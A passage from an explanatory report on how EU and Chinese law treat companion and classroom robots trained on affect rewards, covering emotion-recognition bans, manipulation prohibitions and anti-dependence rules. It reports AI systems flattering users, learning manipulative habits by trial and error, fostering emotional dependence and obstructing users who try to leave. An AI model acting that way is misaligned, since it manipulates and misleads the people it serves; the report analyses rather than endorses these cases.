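| **Who noticed** | Some testers before launch, then the company and the public | The researchers | Outside researchers |
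| **Repair** | Restoring the previous version | Filtering the data, which helped in part | None reported |

The only complete repair was to restore an earlier version, which OpenAI could do because it had kept one. The maker of a robot that keeps learning in each home would need to save a tested policy for every robot and decide who can order its restoration. Letting the partner decide when to restore it might not work, because the partner may like being flattered.

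### Europe: no emotion-reading in schools

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, would keep a commercial version of Tega out of European classrooms unless its makers changed the reward. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons does not cover making a Spanish lesson more engaging.

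The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, which includes physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. A camera that reads faces fits this definition, and a sensor that measures skin response probably does too. A recital (an explanatory passage without binding force) excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A designer who claimed to reward only smiles would struggle to rely on this exclusion if the robot's purpose was to make its partner happy.

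A classroom robot can still learn from quiz answers, or from a child tapping a picture to show whether the game was fun, because neither requires software to read feelings from the child's body. The ban therefore pushes designers towards explicit feedback, which was often already the better signal.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)). It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)). A university may therefore be able to run a trial lawfully in a classroom where a company could not lawfully test a future product, although data-protection law applies to both.

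Outside schools and workplaces, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, they require measures such as risk management and human oversight. Article 50(3) also requires whoever deploys the system to tell people that it is operating. Knowing this may lead people to exaggerate their expressions, as the museum visitors did.

Two other prohibitions in Article 5 cover manipulation in any setting. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that materially distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company isn't exempt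 because its robot learned the behaviour by trial and error. But both also require that the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Eighty extra seconds of chat is unlikely to meet that requirement. A robot that hid a patient's decline by losing to them every day might meet it if the family put off seeing a doctor as a result.

Breaking any of these prohibitions can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

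### China: rules against dependence

China regulates the relationship more directly. Five government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 articles into Japanese.

Under Article 2, the Measures cover services to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, education and research fall outside the Measures only if they involve no such interaction. One game with Pepper in an atrium would probably not count as continuing, but a robot that comforted the same child for two months might, even if it also taught vocabulary. The Measures list text, images, audio and video "and other forms" without naming robots, although Science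 and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) carries a photograph of a child playing Go against one. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) treat the Measures as one layer of a wider framework that also includes new standards for humanoid robots.

Several provisions bear on an affect reward:

- **Flattery.** Article 8(5) prohibits pandering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Read literally, flattery alone is not enough.
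- **Goals.** Article 10 says that providers must not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.
- **Training data.** Article 16 bars providers from training models on sensitive personal information from users' interactions without separate consent, unless another law allows it.
- **Children.** Article 14 prohibits virtual relatives and partners for minors. Other human-like services need a guardian's consent if the child is under 14.
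- **Leaving.** Article 19 requires a provider to stop promptly when the user asks to leave, including by voice, and not to obstruct them by continuing the conversation.

Article 19 seems almost aimed at the companion apps, since messages like "before you go" continue the conversation. Article 10 comes closest to regulating the reward function itself, but it concerns the service's goals. A company that rewards its system for making users smile hasn't chosen dependence as a goal, even if the system learns to encourage dependence as a result. It is unclear whether rewarding time spent would count as one.

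Article 18 also requires a reminder about the length of use after every two hours without a break, though most games with a robot would end well before that. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full translation it applies to everyone.

Xinhua (2026) reports that Chinese rules require platforms to detect emotional distress, whereas European law restricts some ways of detecting emotions. Under Article 13 of the Chinese rules, providers must also respond to extreme mood swings with calming content. A provider could detect distress from the user's words alone. If it used a camera, the same software could be illegal in a European classroom unless the safety exception applied.

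The penalties are small by comparison. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 30 provides for warnings and orders to correct the problem. Companies that refuse, or whose violations are serious, face an order to stop the service and a possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most about $30,000). For a large company, an order to stop the service would matter far more than the fine.

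The Measures encourage companionship for older people and require extra guidance and warnings for them, and special protection for minors. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the use of a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and want the rules to consider people's mental condition. That would matter for the partners Cuayáhuitl had in mind, because the special protections depend on age, and a 50-year-old with a brain illness may be easier to mislead than a healthy 75-year-old.
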